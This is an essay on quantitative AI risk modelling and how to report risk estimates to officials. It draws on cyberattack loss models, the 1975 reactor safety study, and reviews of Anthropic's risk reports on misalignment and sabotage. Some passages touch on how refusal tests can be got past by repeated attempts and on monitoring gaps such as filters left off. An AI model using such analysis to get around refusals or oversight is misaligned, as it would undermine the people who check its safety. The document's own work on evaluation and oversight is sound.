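A test score gives a minister some evidence of what a model can do. To decide how much to spend on a safeguard, the minister also needs to know how much harm the model is likely to cause. Engineers estimate the harm from reactors and aircraft using probabilistic risk assessment. They split the route to an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the estimates, and work out how uncertain the result is.

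### Three uncertain steps

Suppose an analyst wants to know the yearly losses from one kind of cyberattack. Her best guesses are 300 attempts a year, a 10% chance that each succeeds, and $1 million of damage per success:

300 × 0.10 × $1 million = $30 million a year

She thinks each guess could be wrong by a factor of three either way. There could be from 100 to 900 attempts, the chance of success could be from 3.3% to 30%, and the damage from each success could be from $330,000 to $3 million. The losses are about $1.1 million if all three are at the bottom of their ranges and $810 million, or 729 times as much, if all three are at the top.

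The three guesses are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction. Analysts allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. The table shows the results, assuming that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

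| Assumption | 90% range | Mean | Chance of more than $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3, errors unrelated | $4.5 million to $200 million | $59 million | 15% |
| Factor of 3, errors move together | $1.1 million to $810 million | $223 million | 27% |
| Factor of 1.5, errors unrelated | $15 million to $61 million | $33 million | 0.2% |

The best guess is the same in every row, but the means are very different. The mean is always above $30 million because overshooting by a factor of three adds more dollars than undershooting by a factor of three takes away.

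Suppose the government will tolerate losses of up to $100 million a year. A minister who sees only the mean from the first row, $59 million, may think losses are well below the limit, although there is a 15% chance that the true figure exceeds it. The second row may also be more realistic, because if AI turns out to be better at hacking than the analyst expects, more criminals may try, more of them may succeed, and each may do more damage.

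### From hacking tests to dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In a second paper, also from December 2025, they applied it to the nine cyberattack models described earlier. Each model multiplies four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage.

The researchers first use crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate these factors for a world where AI doesn't help attackers. They then ask how AI would change each factor. They describe the AI's capability using two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.

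Researchers rank the tasks in each test by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, an expert imagines an AI model that can reliably do that task and easier ones but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal gang using that model would be to get into a company's network. When a company releases a new model, analysts can find the hardest task it solves and look up the estimates for that task. No data directly links scores on these tests to real losses, so the experts have to rely on their judgment to connect the two.

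For the cyberattack paper, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated everything again.

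The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The nine experts also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' has good reason to give a wide range. Some did this, but others hardly did. Across the nine, the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure for a factor and gave an estimate a third as large.

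### Language models as estimators

A single scenario can take experts weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. It answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human experts'.

The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, its estimates of the increase in total risk from AI were much lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Its five specialists also disagreed less than the humans did. As the imagined AI became more capable, the humans allowed for more extreme losses, while the language model's estimates showed no clear pattern. It sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

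Nobody knows whether the humans or the language model came closer to the truth. But an official who sees five specialists agree may not realise that all five are the same language model given different job descriptions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the invented specialists may have been too similar.

The narrow ranges may also have changed some of the paper's main results. Current AI raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The language model's explanation for the decreases was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled hackers. But the researchers noticed that it had often replaced a wide, lopsided starting range with a much narrower one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the table above, narrowing the ranges from a factor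 of 3 to a factor of 1.5 cuts the mean from $59 million to $33 million.

Murray and colleagues suggest that their results can already help people compare risks and see whether those risks are rising or falling, even though the exact figures are not ready for use. In these two scenarios, however, even the direction of change is in doubt.

### The case for explicit models

Murray and colleagues object that companies' capability thresholds don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the promised safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. With a risk model, a regulator could compare the estimated harm with a stated limit.

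Aviation has such a limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A limit for AI could apply to the expected loss or to the chance of losing more than a certain amount. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the second, and the example above shows why.

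A model can also show which factor experts disagree about, since two experts with very different estimates of total harm may differ only on the number of attackers. Numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses stay the same, someone should review the model, whereas people could defend a prediction of "significantly" higher losses after almost any outcome.

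To test whether reviewers can catch errors, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but he could not have found those errors from the total alone.

Reviewers can miss what a risk model leaves out more easily than what it includes. These models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods, so the estimates may be too high. But they also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and probably give too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which may make the estimates too low. An official can't tell from the total whether it is too high or too low.

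### Reactors and meteors

American nuclear regulators had a similar dispute in the 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a large study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission's officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over as regulator in 1975 and published the accident study's results that October.

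The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team had to estimate the risk of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, from smaller failures because no American commercial reactor had ever had one. They mapped how these failures could combine to cause a melt, then used data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors to estimate how often each combination would occur. They concluded that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With 100 reactors, the chance of one somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 200 a year.

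In the executive summary, the team compared reactors with more familiar dangers:

- An American's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.
- Other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.
- A reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor that did so, at one in a million a year for 100 reactors.

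According to notes under the charts, the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the yearly chance of a core melt could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor. The charts counted only people who died soon after an accident, according to a footnote. Later in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance could also cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades.

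### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty was much too small.

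One of their examples concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be

(1/10,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000

But if one failure in every hundred had a cause that affected all the rods, the chance would be

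1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

The team multiplied these two answers and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number when data are this scarce. They also pointed out that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

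Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable. It concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but it too found the error bars too small, by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely where there was enough data. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

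The reviewers were particularly critical of the executive summary, by far the most read part among policymakers and the public. It did not make the uncertainty clear enough, and people had misused it in debates about reactor safety. In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement that accepted the review's findings and warned that the summary could leave readers with "a misplaced confidence in the validity of the risk estimates" (Hendrie, 1979). This is close to overrating how well a field understands a danger, though neither the reviewers nor the NRC reported testing what readers believed.

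The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable, more than three years after calling the study "soundly based and impressive". It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. If they compared reactors with other dangers, they had to mention the wide uncertainty.

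Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The industry had roughly 500 reactor-years of experience by then. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of one occurring in that time was only about 2.5%. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, but one accident could not prove it.

The accident also restored the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks of cooling water, disruptions to normal operation and human error contributed heavily to the risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. So the study's account of what could go wrong was useful even though its estimate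 of the total risk was not reliable. The NRC now uses probabilistic risk assessment throughout its work, alongside engineers' judgment.

### What reactors had that AI lacks

The reactor study supports Murray and colleagues' argument that a rough first model can be worth building. It also suggests that officials should trust the weak points a model identifies sooner than its estimate of total risk. But Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the parts, and the NRC could keep improving its estimates as reactors ran. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, researchers later reviewed 19,400 reports of reactor events from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have led to a serious accident.

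Researchers who study cyberattacks have much less data. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Data more than a year old may no longer describe how attackers work. Criminals also change their methods when defences improve, a problem that doesn't arise with mechanical failures such as a faulty valve.

Rasmussen's team had to guess some probabilities. Lewis and colleagues accepted this, comparing it to horse racing, where the odds set by experienced people match the results well over many races. The team guessed only the probabilities of individual steps, mostly of kinds they knew well, and not the overall chance of a core melt. In surveys about extinction from AI, by contrast, experts usually have to guess the overall probability.

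The nine cybersecurity experts knew how gangs and company networks operate but had to imagine what future AI would add. Nobody has experience of the most important steps in a scenario where people lose control of a highly capable AI system. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should still map how an accident could unfold and state the limits of what they know, "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond upper and lower bounds.

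## How to present evaluation results and risk estimates

An analyst who follows Lewis and colleagues' advice to state the limits of a risk estimate still has to decide how to word them and where to put them. The main reports on AI risk do this in different ways, so an official who reads several has to learn several vocabularies.

### How current reports describe risk

In their executive summary for governments, Bengio and colleagues express the likelihood of future AI progress in words, calling it "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so the word doesn't help a minister decide which to prepare for. They also report that companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. That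 accurately describes an inconclusive test, but one reader may conclude that such help is likely and another that it is a remote possibility.

Bengio and colleagues are clearer about the quality of the evidence. They distinguish evidence that a harm exists from evidence of its scale, writing that harms such as AI-generated scams are "well-documented", but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

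Anthropic plans to publish a report on the risks from its own models every three to six months, and the second came out on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial run, called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". An official can't tell from "very low" and "low" alone whether the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 1% to 5%.

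A single risk level also can't show when the evidence behind it gets worse, so readers who compare only the levels would miss the change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

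METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

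*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. METR added a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which discouraged readers from treating the interval as the whole uncertainty, and listed reasons why the true figure might be higher or lower. It did more than the other two organisations to warn readers how little a number might mean.

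Wilson and colleagues reviewed academic studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair and found that 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR also read. The company's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Its staff thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

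The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best guess, but it made a close call sound settled. The number 2 matters because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mainly on what it expected from future models.

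Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

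### A format for officials

The table lists seven ways authors can help officials read a result correctly, and which readers researchers have tested each one on. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on officials reading about AI risk.

| What authors should do | Basis |
|---|---|
| Round to what the evidence bears | Tested on the public: exact figures make a speaker seem more confident |
| Print a likelihood word and its range together | Tested on the public: more readers understand the word as intended |
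| Give the sample size beside the interval | Tested on both: it helped online workers, but officials gave it little weight |
| Rate the evidence separately | Tested on both: each group took the quality of the evidence into account |
| Name what nobody measured | Reasoned from principle |
| State what result would have changed the conclusion | Reasoned from principle |
| Name the model and date the claim | Reasoned from principle |

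**Rounding.** The width of the interval shows how many digits to keep. METR's data can't distinguish 1.9 from 2, so "about twice" is precise enough. But when a threshold lies inside the interval, as it did here, authors should say so, because otherwise they can round the estimate to whichever side they prefer.

A company that calls a risk "low" should state the probability range it means. If it can't defend any range, it should drop the word and describe the evidence instead, as the IPCC tells its authors to do. For example, "We found no sign that the model can do this, but our tests were too easy to rule it out" is more useful to a minister than "low".

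**Sample sizes.** Reporting counts makes errors easier to spot. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report counted one missing answer as a negative when summarising a staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's small sample. In a survey of 20 people, one miscounted answer shifts the result by five percentage points, and readers can notice the error only if the report states how many people said yes, said no or didn't answer.

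**Evidence ratings.** A conclusion and the evidence for it need separate ratings, as the same review shows. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement partly on later tests of the model. A minister who saw only that METR agreed might have trusted Anthropic's methods more than METR did.

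A missing check can undermine a safety verdict. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months and that the company downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so it could not have listed it as a known problem. It could only have listed what it hadn't checked, such as whether the filters were running for every group of users. A list of omissions will always be incomplete, but writing one may prompt somebody to make the missing checks.

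**Results that would have changed the conclusion.** A test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would be less likely to pass it. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, then after a pass the chance that the model is safe is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

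If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Officials seldom know these rates, but they can ask which score would have led the company to a different conclusion. If the company can't name one, the test probably didn't affect its decision. Authors should set that score before the test, since afterwards it is easy to choose a limit that the model met. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly propose that, for critical uses of AI, developers be required to state which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them.

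**Models and dates.** A result for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's February claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four companies, sets a good example by putting the assessment dates, 16 February to 16 March, at the top, beside a statement about whether important evidence was redacted.

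### Rewriting "99.7% safe"

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Model X, is "99.7% safe". The claim comes from one test, in which the company's staff sent the model 300 separately written requests for help with breaking into computer networks. The model refused 299 of them, or 99.7%. A better headline would be:

> In June 2026, Model X refused 299 of 300 single-message requests for hacking help with its filters on. It could still fail on up to about 2% of similar requests. Nobody tested it against people who keep trying, and the test does not measure how safe it is in real use.

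A short table would follow.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which model, and when? | Model X, version 2, 3–14 June 2026, filters on |
| What was the test? | 300 requests in English, one message each, marked by company staff |
| How likely is a failure on another such request? | Very unlikely (0.1% to 2%), based on 1 failure in 300 |
| What did nobody test? | Repeated attempts, long conversations, other languages, filters off |
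| How strong is the evidence? | Moderate for similar requests, weak for real attacks, where the failure rate could be higher or lower |
| What would have changed the conclusion? | Four or more failures, a limit set before the test |

"Refused" replaces "safe" because the staff observed refusals. The counts replace 99.7% because one more failure would have changed that figure to 99.3%.

The range of 0.1% to 2% is a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method and rounded. Even if the model had refused every request, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 1%, by the rule of three. The table puts the range beside "very unlikely" so that readers don't have to guess what the phrase means, and includes the sample size in the same row.

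The headline should include the effect of repeated attempts because it could change a minister's decision. If each attempt is independent and the model fails once in 300 requests, someone who tries 50 times has about a 15% chance of getting help. At a failure rate of 2%, the chance is 64%. The other omissions matter too, but a headline listing them all would be too long to quote.

The evidence gets two ratings because the test is fairly good evidence about similar requests but poor evidence about real attackers. A single rating of "moderate" would overstate the evidence about real attackers.

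The company decided in advance to delay the release if the test could not rule out a failure rate above 3%. Three failures in 300 give an upper limit of 2.9% on the failure rate, and four give 3.4%, so four failures would delay the release. A regulator may think 3% is far too lenient, but can now argue with the company about a specific figure.

### What survives retelling

A minister will probably never see that table. Staff shorten reports and tend to cut the caveats. Within a month, AP (2026) had summarised METR's finding in one sentence, as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the range and the fact that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

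METR offered its range of 1.3 to 3 as a judgment about which figures would not be surprising. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic to the chair of a House of Commons committee, kept the words "well-specified tasks" but left out the range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the range but called it a confidence interval, which made it sound like the output of a calculation.

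Authors can't stop others from cutting the limits of a result, but they can make the important ones hard to cut by putting them in the same sentence as the result. They can check a draft by deleting everything from the first "but" or "although" onward and seeing whether the rest is still true. If the company writes "Model X is 99.7% safe, although we tested only single messages", only the original overstatement remains. In the rewritten headline, the part before "but" is still true and includes the date, the filters and the kind of request.

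The rewritten headline is also about 50 words long, so a journalist or an aide may prefer a rival's five-word claim. Authors can reduce this problem by supplying their own short version, such as "Model X refused 299 of 300 simple test requests". This leaves out a lot, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measure of overall safety.

### Caveats as a reason to wait

Someone who opposes a safety rule can quote every caveat in a report and ask the government to wait for better evidence, and someone selling a model can use the same caveats to dismiss a worrying result. In the experiment on eye protection, the label "low quality" made the protection seem less effective, so a label can lead readers to discount a result even when nobody intends it.

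Authors can make a caveat harder to misuse by saying in which direction the estimate may be wrong. "The true rate could be several times higher" is more useful to a minister than "the evidence is limited". They can also say whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose a proposed duty to report internal progress would be worthwhile whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The minister then doesn't need to wait for a better estimate. If the duty would make sense only for a speedup above 2, the minister can weigh the possible value of more evidence against the danger of delay.

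Regulators can also decide in advance how a threshold treats uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a factor of 2, and take METR's estimate of 1.9, with its interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company has not crossed the threshold if the central estimate has to reach 2 or the whole interval has to lie above 2, but it has crossed it if the rule only requires that a factor of 2 can't be ruled out. A company that may choose the rule after seeing the result can therefore choose whether it has crossed the threshold. A rule that counts uncertainty against the company gives it a reason to produce better evidence, though it will also produce more false alarms.

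### Authors with a stake

A company that reports on its own models chooses the tests, the words and the level of detail, and it loses money if the conclusion delays a product. In experiments by Thaler and colleagues, people were more likely to choose ranges when they had a reason to mislead and words when they had a reason to persuade. A required format would limit these choices, but a company could still fill it in with results from the test that makes its model look safest.

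Self-reporting also has advantages, since the company knows things that nobody else does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. A format that penalised candour might end such disclosures.

Independent authors can catch mistakes that a company misses or has no reason to look for. After METR reviewed the February report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But reviewers may be only partly independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November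 assessment, but that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can allow for such pressures only if authors disclose them, as METR did.

Even a fully independent author can't help much if readers can't check the evidence. White refused to give the Commons committee the unredacted assessment, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish the material doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

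His proposal would keep the details from rival developers while letting elected officials examine the evidence behind METR's conclusion. Committee members would need technical advisers to interpret what they read, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. But without some arrangement like this, readers of a public report have to take its evidence rating largely on the author's word.

### Trying drafts on officials

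Wilson and colleagues have proposed an AI Risk Report Card, a standard way to report evaluation results, and they say that researchers should still test whether it is useful. The format above also needs testing. Its parts seem sensible, but together they could still confuse readers, and the people who wrote it are poorly placed to judge whether they do.

An author can test a draft in an afternoon by giving it to ten legislative aides and asking each to write one sentence about it for their member. If a phrase misleads 30% of aides, the chance that at least one of the ten will misread it is 1 − 0.70^10, or about 97%. The author can then fix the phrase and repeat the test with different aides.

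To compare two report formats, researchers could randomly assign officials to read either the usual report or the new one, then ask them how likely the model is to fail, what nobody tested and what they would do next. Researchers should also ask officials how well they think experts understand the danger, since studies of officials have rarely measured that. With 64 officials per format, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Having the same chance of detecting a difference half as large would take about 256 per format.

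The smaller study is feasible, because Friedman and colleagues recruited about 200 officials at each of two military colleges. Government institutes that publish AI evaluations could run the study with their own readers before choosing a format.
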